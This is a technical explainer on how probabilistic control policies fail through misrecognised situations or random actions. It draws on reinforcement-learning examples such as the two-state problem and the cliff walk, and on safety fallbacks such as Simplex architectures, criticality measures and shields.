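# Failures of probabilistic control policies: misrecognised situations and random actions

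## How a probabilistic policy chooses an action, and two ways it fails

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its actions based on what it senses. Warehouse robots, driverless taxis and software agents that click through web pages for people all have one. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for the same input. A probabilistic policy, which engineers also call stochastic, gives each available action a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on machines that learn by trial and error, defines a policy in general as a mapping from states to the probabilities of selecting each action.

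Such a policy can do the wrong thing for two reasons. In misrecognition, the machine mistakes its situation and takes an action that would suit the supposed situation but does damage in the real one. In a random action, the machine has the situation right, but the random draw selects an action that the policy itself rates below another. The two failures need largely different remedies, because a better camera does not prevent a bad draw, and a vehicle whose policy has no randomness can still hit an obstacle the camera missed.

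### One decision, step by step

The state is how the world is, and the observation is what the system senses of it, which can be wrong. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner. The robot cannot determine where it is from one observation, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state it might be in. They split the controller into a state estimator, which revises the belief after each action and observation, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action. Misrecognition arises in the estimator or the sensors that feed it, while random actions arise in the policy.

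The estimator uses Bayes' rule. For each possible new state, it adds up the chances of arriving there from each old state, weighting each chance by the old belief in that old state. It multiplies the total by the chance of the new observation in that new state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

One simple example of theirs has four squares in a row, with the goal in the third from the left. The other three squares look identical. The robot can move east or west, and a move works nine times in ten; otherwise the robot goes the opposite way. A wall at either end stops it. At the start the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three blank squares. It moves east and sees no goal, which leaves 10% on the first square and 45% on each of the other two. Suppose it now moves east again, and that the action after that comes from a simple probabilistic policy, one that picks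 blindly between east and west a tenth of the time. The decision then runs like this:

1. The robot senses a blank square.
2. The estimator revises the belief to 10% for the first square, 16% for the second and 74% for the last.
3. The policy assigns probabilities. West is the better bet, because it leads from the last square to the goal. West gets 95% and east gets 5%, half of the blind tenth.
4. A random number generator draws one of the two, nearly always west.
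5. The wheels turn, and one time in ten the robot ends up going the wrong way regardless.

The robot might be in the second square, where moving west takes it away from the goal, however sensible the choice was. The random draw might select east instead. The wheels might also slip, but that is neither of the two failures, because the policy chose well and the hardware did something else.

If the estimator is sound, a robot with a belief of 74% should still turn out to be in the second square about one time in six, so that outcome alone does not make the belief a mistake. An estimator with a wrong model of its sensors or surroundings is worse, because it produces confident beliefs that the facts do not support. Kaelbling and colleagues guarantee optimal behaviour only if the model is correct, and a real machine may not have a correct model.

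Designers include the random tenth of choices in step 3 mostly so that the policy can learn. Sutton and Barto call this rule ε-greedy: it takes the best-rated action most of the time, but with a small probability ε it chooses among all the actions with equal chances. They compared it with a rule that always takes the best-rated action, on 2,000 made-up problems with ten options of unknown value. The always-best rule found the best option in only about a third of the problems, because a few unlucky early samples gave that option a low estimate and the rule never tried it again. With ε at 0.1, the learner usually found the best option. But it can never choose that option more than 91% of the time, even once its estimates are right, because it chooses it deliberately 90% of the time and by chance in a tenth of the remaining 10%. This kind of exploration noise keeps lowering performance after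 there is nothing left to learn, unless someone reduces ε.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to software, where the state is the condition of the computer, the observation is a screenshot, and the actions are clicks and typing. In these agents, the random draw usually comes from the underlying language model, which samples its output piece by piece.

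### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A commuter who takes the wrong motorway exit because two exits look alike in the dark will probably take it again tomorrow, and so will other drivers with the same eyesight who see the same sign. Another commuter knows the fastest route but rolls a die each morning and tries a side street if it lands on six. His slow mornings follow no pattern and can't be predicted from anything about the road.

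The most useful practical difference between the two failures is that misrecognition tends to recur whenever the same situation does, while random errors are scattered across situations. If a thousand machines run the same software, they can all misrecognise the same situation. A small chance of a random error at each step still adds up over many steps.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related split in the errors of language models. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini answered each question in a set of hard science problems 320 times, and the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, but bias did not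 change. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces variance but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Bias and variance are imperfect signs of misrecognition and random action, respectively. The decomposition uses only outcomes, so a consistent error might come from a badly specified goal rather than a misread situation. Misrecognition can also cause variance, since a system with a noisy sensor may misread a scene on one attempt and read it correctly on the next. A repeated error is good evidence of misrecognition, but someone still has to check what the system sensed and inferred. Averaging over attempts can reduce variance, but Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for actions in the world, because the state typically cannot be reset.

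### From a wrong action to harm

Most wrong actions do no harm. Either something catches them or they happen at a moment when they hardly matter. A rough formula keeps these apart:

expected harm = chance of a wrong action × chance that the fallback does not catch it × severity if it goes uncaught

Both failures contribute to the chance of a wrong action. The chance that the fallback misses a wrong action must be calculated only over cases where one has already happened, and this is easy to get wrong. A fallback that works 99% of the time overall may work far less often in those cases, for instance because it relies on the same camera as the main system.

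A fallback is the simpler behaviour a system switches to when it should no longer rely on its policy, and the monitor is the component that determines when to switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which the fallback controller guarantees safety but may reduce performance. Control returns to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a fallback worked. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The main controller here was the pilot, and the system could take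 over without determining why he had stopped flying.

The rescue worked because there was still enough height left. A state is recoverable if the fallback can still prevent the harm. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) define recoverable states as those from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on, allowing for the system's physical inertia. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it will in about 14 milliseconds, and braking cannot prevent the crash. A monitor that reacts only to a visible violation will often react after the state has stopped being recoverable.

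For road vehicles, the fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. How the vehicle stops depends on the setting. In *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt where it is.

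Under SAE International's definitions, an automated system performs its fallback after a relevant system failure, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions its makers designed it for. Misrecognition need not meet either condition, so a detector that is working properly can mistake a person for empty road without triggering the fallback.

The harm done by a wrong action varies greatly from moment to moment. In the video game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm while the ball is far off, but loses the point when the ball is close. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* to introduce a measure they call criticality. It is the total future reward expected under the policy, minus the total expected if random actions replace the policy's own for the next n steps. They derive from it a safety margin, the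 number of random actions the system can take before the expected loss of reward exceeds a chosen tolerance. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, 47% of the player program's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so a human supervisor who watched only those moments could in principle prevent nearly half of the losses.

Criticality in this sense is a better measure for random actions than for misrecognition. It averages over actions chosen with equal probability, so if one action in ten is disastrous and the rest are harmless, the criticality is about a tenth of the loss from the disastrous action. A misrecognition that makes the policy choose that action every time causes the full loss.

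### The same belief, two different right actions

Suppose a warehouse robot has to decide at each aisle whether to drive on or stop. There is a person in 1% of the aisles. The robot's detector reports "clear" in 5% of the aisles with a person and in 98% of the empty ones.

Of 100,000 aisles, 1,000 contain a person and 99,000 are empty. The detector reports "clear" in 50 of the occupied aisles and 97,020 of the empty ones. When it reports "clear", the odds that the aisle is empty are therefore about 1,940 to 1, which seems like ample reason to drive on.

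Whether the robot should drive on after a "clear" depends on how much worse a collision is than a needless stop. Assume the worst case, in which the robot hits every person it fails to see. Driving on after every "clear" then causes 50 collisions, while stopping after every "clear" causes 97,020 needless stops. If the robot is light and slow, and a collision is 10 times as bad as a needless stop, the 50 collisions are as bad as 500 needless stops, so the robot should drive. If the robot is a loaded forklift, and a collision is 10,000 times as bad, they are as bad as 500,000 needless stops, so it should stop. The detector and the belief are the same in both warehouses. The right action changes when a collision is more than about 1,940 times as bad as a needless stop, which matches the odds of 1,940 to 1 that the path is clear when the detector reports "clear".

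A forklift that stops at every aisle is not much use. Under the harm formula, one way to avoid this is to add a fallback, such as a bumper that cuts the motor on first contact. Suppose the bumper prevents injury in nine out of ten collisions. Five serious collisions remain, with a total harm of 50,000, so driving on is again the right choice even at the higher stakes. For that, the bumper has to prevent injury in a little over 80% of collisions.

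Another solution is to look again before acting. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the right door, a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, and a penalty of 1 for listening. If the agent has only one decision to make, opening a door is better than listening only when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time, so one listen is not enough. Over a long run of such choices, the best plan is to keep listening until one side is two reports ahead. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five.

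If the detector's errors on each look are independent, as they are for each listen in the tiger puzzle, a second "clear" would raise the forklift's odds from 1,940 to 1 to about 38,000 to 1, past the 10,000 mark. But if the detector missed a person because he was crouching behind a pallet, and he is still crouching there, the second look will miss him too. This could be true of all 50 people it overlooked, in which case a second look would make none of them safer.

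## Two states that look the same: when acting at random is the better choice

A policy that always responds to the same view with the same action will repeat its mistake for as long as the view lasts, just as the forklift's second look can repeat the error of the first. A policy that chooses its actions at random will sometimes do something different. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan used an example with only two states to prove that acting at random can produce much better results.

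### The two-state problem

The system can be in state a or state b, and in either state it can take action A or action B. It gets the same observation in both, so it can't tell from what it senses which state it is in.

- In state a, action B pays R and moves the system to state b. Action A costs R and leaves it in a.
- In state b, action A pays R and moves the system to state a. Action B costs R and leaves it in b.

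Action A therefore always leads from either state to state a, where A loses. Likewise, B always leads to b, where B loses. After the first step, repeating the last action always loses R and switching always gains R.

Singh and colleagues mostly consider memoryless policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current observation and don't change over time. They score a policy by its discounted total reward, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

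| Policy | Discounted total | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and takes the paying action | R/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, unlucky first step | −R + γR/(1−γ) | 8 |
| Flips a fair coin at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, lucky first step | R − γR/(1−γ) | −8 |

Singh and colleagues draw four numbered facts from this problem:

1. Confusing just two states can cost any amount. A memoryless deterministic policy can only take A for ever or B for ever. At best it collects R once and then loses R on every later step. Compared with full sight it loses 2γR/(1−γ), which is 18 in the example, and raising R raises the loss in proportion.
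2. The best random policy can beat the best fixed one by any amount. A fair coin repeats the last action half the time and switches half the time, so its expected payoff is zero at every step. Its lead over the luckiest fixed policy is R(2γ−1)/(1−γ), or 8 here. The lead is positive if γ is above 0.5. Below that, the one early win outweighs all the later losses.
3. The best random policy can still fall short of full sight by any amount. The coin earns 0 and full sight earns R/(1−γ).
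4. The best policy may have to change over time. Alternating loses on the first step at worst, and after that every step is a switch and pays R.

To confirm the third fact, we need to check that no other mixture beats the fair coin. A policy that takes A with probability p switches actions on a fraction 2p(1−p) of its steps and repeats its last action on the rest, so its long-run average payoff is −R(2p−1)² per step. This is zero when p is one half and negative for every other p. For example, a policy that takes one action 90% of the time loses 0.64R per step on average.

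A fixed rule does badly here because its actions keep returning it to the state where it is wrong. Flipping a coin uses no more information about the state, but it breaks that loop half the time. Alternating does better still, because a system that remembers its last action can tell exactly which state it is in. An estimator of the kind Kaelbling and colleagues describe would assign 50% to each state at first and 100% to the correct one after one step, and its total would average 9.

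Singh and colleagues leave alternation out of their search because it requires memory, and they concede that the only reason for this restriction is "computational economics". Remembering one action takes very little memory on most machines today, so the example is better read as a warning about policies that lack the memory they need. The coin flip is also not a failure of the random-action kind, because the policy rates A and B equally and the draw therefore never picks a lower-rated action.

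### A corridor, a grid and a job queue

Sutton and Barto give a slightly bigger example. A walker starts in the leftmost square of a three-square corridor, with a goal beyond the right-hand end, and each step gives a reward of −1. "Right" and "left" work normally in the first and third squares but do the opposite in the middle one, and all three squares look identical to the walker. If it always chooses right, it moves back and forth between the first two squares forever, and if it always chooses left, it stays against the wall in the first square.

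An ε-greedy learner with ε at 0.1 can only end up near one of these two policies. If it favours right, it picks right 95% of the time and needs about 44 steps on average. If it favours left, it needs about 82. Either way, it gets out only because it sometimes explores at random. The best random policy picks right about 59% of the time and needs about 11.6 steps.

If the walker goes right with probability p, the expected number of steps from the start is (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A fair coin takes 12 steps on average, compared with about 11.7 at the best p, so most of the gain comes from not always choosing the same action. Memory again works better than chance, because a walker that counts its steps can go right, left, right and arrive in three.

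To find a probability like 59%, a learner has to adjust the probabilities themselves. Policy gradient methods do this by making small changes to the policy's settings that raise the expected reward. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan proposed a related method in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. It estimates how much better or worse than average each action does under each observation, and shifts a little probability towards the better ones. They proved that it reaches a local maximum, a policy that no small change of this kind improves, though a very different policy might be better.

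In 1998 Williams and Singh tested a variant in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. On the two-state problem, the learner started out choosing A 10% of the time and B 90%, and moved close to an even split. They also used a grid world with 11 squares, where the learner can sense only walls directly to its east and west, and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty square. The best fixed memoryless policy earned 0.024 per step and the learned random one earned 0.047. An earlier method with memory had earned 0.12, so randomness recovered only part of what the learner lost by not knowing where it was.

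Their job queue is closer to a system an engineer might build. At each step, a job of one of three types arrives, and the controller assigns it to one of three servers. Each server is fastest at one type and has room for ten jobs. The controller is given the job's type but not the state of the queues. The best fixed rule sends every job to the server that specialises in its type. This places 87% of jobs and drops the rest because that server is full. The learned random rule places 95%.

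A specialist finishes about 0.38 jobs of its own type per step, however long its queue, but jobs of the most common type arrive at 0.5 per step. The fixed rule therefore permanently overloads one server. The learned policy sends about a quarter of the most common jobs to the specialist in the rarest type, which has spare capacity. Choosing at random spreads the load without the controller needing to see the queues, though a controller that could see them would presumably do better.

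### Does randomness make a learned controller safer?

In these problems the designer knows that the states look alike, but a learned controller can also be wrong without anyone knowing where. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for simulated cars, drones and walking robots using only recordings of earlier runs. The machines had to move fast between two boundaries or circle inside a safe region, and they incurred a cost whenever they broke the rules. On the paper's scale, a cost above 1 is unsafe.

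The main controller outputs an average action and a spread, then picks an action at random from that range. Its cost averaged 0.72 over five tasks, against 4.55 for a deterministic version. Most of this gap comes from one task, a car running between boundaries, where the deterministic version scored 17.53. Without that task the averages are much closer, at about 0.79 and 1.30, but the random version was still below the limit on every task and the deterministic version on none. The deterministic version earned slightly more reward.

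Liu and colleagues suggest a possible cause. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the recordings contain only the first two, which are safe. The controller wrongly infers that the third is also safe, when it has a cost of 10. A deterministic policy takes the third action every time, while a policy that chooses actions in proportion to their reward takes it half the time, which reduces the expected cost from 10 to 5.

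Acting at random would be a defence against misrecognition in the broad sense, because an error that repeats every time would instead repeat half the time. The protection is limited, since the chance of never taking the bad action over ten visits to that state is less than one in a thousand. Halving the harm is useful when it adds up gradually, like time spent over a boundary line, but if the first occurrence is a fatal collision, the random policy only delays it.

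The experiment also doesn't establish why the random controller was safer. Liu and colleagues compared controllers with two different output stages, and an output stage affects both what a controller learns and how it acts afterwards. The random controller may have been safer because it learned better, not because it chose actions at random when running. When they removed the part of the training that rewards extra randomness, the average cost rose only from 0.72 to 0.74. If randomness were the main reason, one might expect a larger change.

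Caution can also give the same protection. In the three-action example, a controller that avoided actions missing from its recordings would always take the second action and incur no cost. Liu and colleagues tested a similar approach by training a controller to imitate only the safe recordings. Its average cost was 0.39, lower than their own method's, but its reward fell from 83 to 71.

### Why a single decision seldom needs a coin

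The expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of its options' values, so it can't exceed the value of the best option. When a single decision is judged only by its expected value, some fixed action is therefore at least as good as any random mixture of actions. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* contains a result that seems to contradict this.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) treats limited training experience as uncertainty about which of several possible worlds a system is in. One of its proofs uses two worlds and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always gives a reward of 0. Switching gives a reward of 1 in the likely world and −c in the unlikely one. If the unlikely world has a probability of 1%, "always switch" is the best policy with 99% probability. Yet if c is 199, its average reward is −1 per step, while a policy that picks between the two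 actions at random averages −0.5.

A policy that is almost certainly right can therefore do worse than acting at random. "Always stay" loses nothing and does better than both. As with the forklift, the remedy is to weigh the rare bad case properly, which acting at random does poorly.

Judged by expected value alone, acting at random can beat every fixed choice only when the decision is repeated. Suppose a delivery robot faces two identical doors and has been wrongly trained to treat the locked one as unlocked. A deterministic policy with no memory will push the locked door forever, while a random one will soon try the other. This works because a failed push does little harm and leaves the robot facing the same choice again. It would not work if the wrong door opened onto a staircase, because the robot would fall and could not try again.

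Two works extend the argument to learned policies in general. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), a thesis, notes that some deterministic policy is always optimal in a known environment whose state the system can see, but that deterministic policies can "fail in a miserable way" when the environment is not fully known. It recommends randomness that reflects the system's uncertainty. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly proposes tying the randomness to what the system does not know about its environment, rather than to chance events in that environment. A robot would then act consistently in familiar places and try alternatives in unfamiliar ones. That makes sense for the two doors, but in a dangerous place an uncertain robot should usually stop or hand over to its fallback instead of experimenting.

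Facing an opponent is the other standard reason to randomise. Singh and colleagues point out that the best strategies in game theory are often random because neither player knows the other's move, which is therefore a hidden state. Williams and Singh tested this with a five-option version of scissors, paper, stone, in which the simulated opponent learned to predict the player. Every fixed choice lost 1 per round in the long run, while the best random mixture of choices broke even.

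### Switching the noise off

Engineers often want to remove the randomness from learned controllers used in physical machines. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) say that stochastic policies typically fail the standards of reliability, safety and traceability that apply to self-driving vehicles, industrial plants and robots. A common practice is to train with noise and then remove it before deployment. Montenegro and colleagues analysed how this affects performance.

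They model the training policy as a deterministic policy with random noise added to each action. The noise averages zero and has size σ in each dimension of the action. Removing it changes the expected total reward by at most L√d × σ, where d is the number of dimensions and L measures how sharply the reward responds to a change in the action. The deterministic policy then falls short of the best one by at most twice that amount. They construct a case in which it falls short by at least 0.28 times L√d × σ, so no one can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

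Training with less noise narrows the gap but slows learning. In the guarantees for noise added to actions, the amount of data needed grows as 1/σ² or 1/σ⁴, depending on how smoothly the environment responds, so halving the noise multiplies that amount by 4 or 16.

None of this contradicts the two-state problem, because Montenegro and colleagues assume that the policy has access to the state. They also assume that a small change in the action has a limited effect, so removing the noise from the policy leaves a deterministic one that works about as well. The coin flip has no comparable deterministic version, since replacing it with a fixed action lowers the total from 0 to -8 at best.

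In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues extended the analysis to tasks with safety limits. They proved that their algorithm can train with noise, drop it, and still converge to the best deterministic policy that meets the limits. The proof needs a condition that, roughly, prevents training from getting stuck on a much worse policy. The limits apply to expected costs, so a policy can meet them and still have far higher costs on a particular run. Under such limits, a random policy can also do better than the best deterministic one. Suppose one action earns 1 at a cost of 2, another earns nothing and costs nothing, and the expected cost may be at most 1. Choosing each action half the time earns 0.5 on average at an expected cost of 1, while the only deterministic policy that meets the limit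 earns nothing.

The objection about traceability is easier to answer. A random policy is a deterministic function with one more input, the random number. *Retriever* (2026) applies this idea in a system that controls robots through long manipulation tasks, where the random numbers enter as an explicit stream of events. If engineers record that stream along with the timed sensor readings, they can replay a run and see which draw produced which action. Replay helps investigators after an accident, but it doesn't prevent the policy from drawing a harmful action.

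Choosing actions at random can still add some loss of its own. *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026), which studies systems that choose which evidence to gather next and when to stop, gives separate guarantees for a policy that always takes its top-rated action and for one that samples. Sampling adds a term that depends on temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. For each decision, the extra expected loss is at most the temperature times the logarithm of the number of available actions, up to the largest loss that one choice can cause. This term remains even if the system has copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly. Designers of language-model agents face the same choice when they decide whether to sample the output. Near a cliff edge, a single draw can cause a much larger loss than the average.

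Randomness offers no lasting advantage to a system that sees the state and has no safety limits to meet. In 1994, Singh and colleagues already treated it as known that some deterministic policy is optimal in any such problem with finitely many states and actions. When safety limits apply, the 2025 proof reaches only the best deterministic policy, which a random one may beat. None of these results tests Liu and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns controllers that misjudge actions missing from their data. A direct test would train one controller with a spread, then run it with random draws on and off, in situations its recordings cover and in ones they don't.

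## A walk along a cliff edge: what a random action costs in a dangerous place

A random step near a drop can do great harm, unlike a random push at a locked door, which does almost none. The cliff walk, a standard exercise from Sutton and Barto, quantifies the difference.

The walker moves up, down, left or right on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each ordinary move. If it moves into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start, and the episode continues until it reaches the goal. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a ready-made software version, the walker always receives its exact position, so it can't misrecognise where it is. Any fall by a trained walker therefore comes from a random action.

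The shortest route goes up one square, along the cliff edge and down to the goal, and takes 13 moves. A route one row further from the cliff takes 15, and a route along the top row takes 17.

### Why one learner takes the edge and the other does not

Sutton and Barto ran two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, on this grid, both exploring with the ε-greedy rule at ε = 0.1. Each method keeps a table of estimates of the total reward from each square to the goal, with one entry for every possible move. After each move, it adds the reward just received to an estimate for the next square, then shifts the old table entry part of the way towards that sum. The methods differ only in which estimate they use for the next square. Q-learning uses the highest one, while Sarsa first picks its next move, which may be random, and uses the estimate for that move.

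Suppose the next square is on the edge, in the sixth column, seven moves from the goal. The correct estimates for a walker that never errs are −7 for "right", −9 for "up" and "left", and −113 for "down". The −113 is made up of −100 for the fall and −13 for walking the whole route again.

- Q-learning always uses −7.
- Sarsa uses −7 in 92.5% of its updates and each of the other three values in 2.5%. Its average is 0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−9 − 9 − 113) = −9.75.

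Sarsa therefore lowers the value of this square by 2.75 points because of the random moves. The same happens at every square along the edge, and each reduction also lowers the values of the squares before it. At the beginning of the edge, the reductions add up to more than 25 points, while the detour along the top row takes only four extra moves. Sarsa learns the longer path through the upper part of the grid, and Q-learning learns the path along the edge.

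Q-learning's estimates are correct for a walker that never acts at random, but during training the walker does, and it sometimes falls. On Sutton and Barto's chart of 500 episodes, Sarsa scores better than Q-learning once the early learning is over. The average score of each path follows from the rules of the grid:

| Path | Score with no random actions | Average score with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
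| Along the edge | −13 | about −50 |
| One row back | −15 | about −21 |
| Top row | −17 | about −22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first row of clearance. A walker one row back falls only if it draws "down" and then draws "down" again before it steps back up, which happens on roughly 0.6% of trips.

Sarsa learns about the −113 only when it happens to draw it, so its estimates are noisy. A variant called Expected Sarsa calculates the −9.75 directly, weighting all four estimates by the policy's probabilities. In results that Sutton and Barto reproduce, it did better than Sarsa over a wide range of learning rates. They also point out that if ε gradually falls to zero, both original methods end up on the edge path, because the safer route is better only while the walker is still acting at random.

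### How a small chance adds up

A random action comes up one time in ten and is "down" one time in four, so the chance of stepping off the edge is 2.5% per move. The chance of getting past all ten squares is 0.975 multiplied by itself ten times, or 77.6%. That leaves a 22.4% chance of a fall, ignoring detours. (The start square adds a little more, because "right" from there also leads into the cliff.)

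In general, if each step carries an independent chance q of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)^n

This is close to n × q when the risk is small, but it never exceeds 100%. Ten trips along the edge involve 100 risky moves, and the chance of at least one fall is 92%. Even if the chance of falling at each step were one in a thousand, the chance of at least one fall over 1,000 steps would be 63%. Keeping the risk of a single trip below 1% would require lowering ε from 0.1 to about 0.004.

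The formula assumes independence, which a random number generator provides. It doesn't apply to a walker that misjudges where the edge is, since that walker may fall at the first square every time or never fall at all.

A similar build-up weakens the safety guarantee when engineers modify a policy they already trust. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts from a policy with a known upper limit on its chance of breaking a safety rule, then trains a new policy that is never more than r times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. Over T steps, the new policy's chance of breaking the rule is at most the old limit times r^T.

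For example, if the old policy completes 1,000 test runs without a violation, its chance of a violation per run is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If r is 1.05, the upper limit on the new policy's chance is 3.4% over 50 steps and 39% over 100. By 120 steps the limit is above 100%, which makes it useless. The true risk may be far lower, and Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be very conservative for long episodes.

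### The same noise above a ditch and above a ravine

If the cliff were a shallow ditch, the walker would lose 2 points climbing out and carry on from where it was. It would still draw "down" about 0.25 times per trip, so it would lose half a point to the ditch on average. Moving one row back would lose 2 points in extra moves, so the edge would now be the better path, even with the noise. The two paths would be about equal if each drop lost the walker 8 points.

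Now suppose that the drop destroys the robot instead of sending it back to the start. The chance of falling is still 22% per trip. On average, the robot completes about three and a half trips before it is destroyed, and only 8% of robots survive ten.

The original cliff lies between these cases, because the walker loses points when it falls but can try again. It can therefore learn by falling, and on the edge path it falls about once in every three episodes. A robot that can be destroyed needs information about the drop before its first trip. The size of the penalty also matters, because it determines how heavily a learner weighs a fall. If the designer of the fragile robot had set the penalty at 5 points, the edge path would be a reasonable choice even for Sarsa.

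### Measuring how dangerous a moment is

On the top row, a walker loses at most a point or two to a random move. Grushin and colleagues measure criticality as the average reward lost to n random actions in a row. A walker that follows the shortest route and is in the sixth column loses an average of 27.5 points to one random move on the edge, 1 point one row back and 0.75 on the top row. One row back, it loses an average of 8.6 points to two random moves, because the second can send it over the cliff. If it may lose at most 5 points on average, its safety margin is zero random moves on the edge, one move one row back and three on the top row.

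In a grid this small, anyone can calculate these numbers by hand. For the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues estimated them in a simulator, where a lost game harms nobody:

1. Run the game to a chosen moment and save its exact state.
2. Let the policy play on, and record its reward over the next 459 steps. Later rewards count for so little that ignoring them causes an error of about 1%.
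3. Go back to the saved state, replace the next n actions with random ones, and let the policy continue from there.
4. Repeat step 3 at least ten times, until the average is accurate enough, and subtract it from the reward in step 2.

For two games and two learning programs, this took about a week on a desktop computer, so it is far too slow to use during play. In real time they instead used the gap between the policy's ratings of its best and worst actions. They compared this gap with the slow estimate at 1,000 moments for each pairing of game and program, then built a table that converts the gap into a safety margin meant to hold 95% of the time. On moments held back for testing, the underlying limits held at least 93% of the time.

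In Beamrider, a single random action seldom mattered unless the quick number was high, but 16 in a row usually did damage even when the number was low. With a tolerance of one point, one program's safety margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole games and 2.5 just before its ship was destroyed. The 47% of losses mentioned earlier is the figure for this program, and the figure for the other was only 22%. Both percentages describe the last moment before the loss, which is very late for a human supervisor to step in.

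The quick number also comes from the policy's own ratings. A policy that has not learned about the cliff may rate all four moves about equally, and the number will then be low beside the cliff, where it should be high.

Random actions are a crude model of how robots go wrong, since a robot arm is more likely to be a few millimetres off than to move in a random direction. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define criticality as the most damage that a small, bounded error in the action can do. To estimate it, they train a second program to make the robot fail by adding small disturbances to its movements. When a robot picks up a hammer, the most critical phase is lining up the gripper over the handle, just before contact. Two older measures, based on the whole range of possible actions, missed this phase and peaked during contact.

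They then retrained the robots with extra weight on the critical moments. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although one task, inserting a peg, did not improve. On a real arm, success at hanging a roll of tape on a hook rose from 14 to 22 of 25 attempts. These gains suggest that the measure identifies critical moments, but it probably overstates the danger from random noise, because noise seldom pushes in the worst direction. It also requires the robot to practise failing, which Ciftci and colleagues concede may be difficult where failures have serious consequences.

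### Making the draw safe

Turning off the random actions after training improves the Q-learning walker's score from about −50 to −13, and it never falls off the cliff. The Sarsa walker improves only from about −22 to −17. Q-learning therefore produces the better final policy despite its worse training score, and an engineer who chose between the two by training score would deploy Sarsa's slower route.

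Switching off the noise after training does not prevent falls during training. Montenegro and colleagues analyse another way to explore, which disturbs the policy's settings once at the start of each run instead of disturbing every action. The walker would then face one random draw per trip instead of ten, but a bad draw would affect the whole trip. In their later experiments with safety limits, learning was much less erratic with this method, though too much noise could impair it.

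Setting ε to zero does not remove randomness in the world itself. Gymnasium has a slippery version of the cliff in which the walker sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. If it slipped downwards on 2.5% of its moves, a trip along the edge would still carry a 22% risk of falling, and the longer path would again be better. A policy without memory may also need to act randomly where different states look the same, as in the two-state problem.

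Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 on only the ten edge squares cuts the risk of falling off the cliff from 22% to about 2.5% per trip, and the walker can still explore everywhere else. Someone has to identify the dangerous squares first, and a single overlooked square carries a 2.5% risk by itself. The walker also learns more slowly where ε is lower, and if its best-rated move there is wrong, it repeats that mistake more often.

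*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield, a component that blocks or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. On the grid, the shield would remove "down" from the random draw on the edge squares and "right" at the start. The walker could then explore freely, and a bad draw would waste only a move or two. The textbook adds that the policy should learn from the action carried out, not only from the one it proposed.

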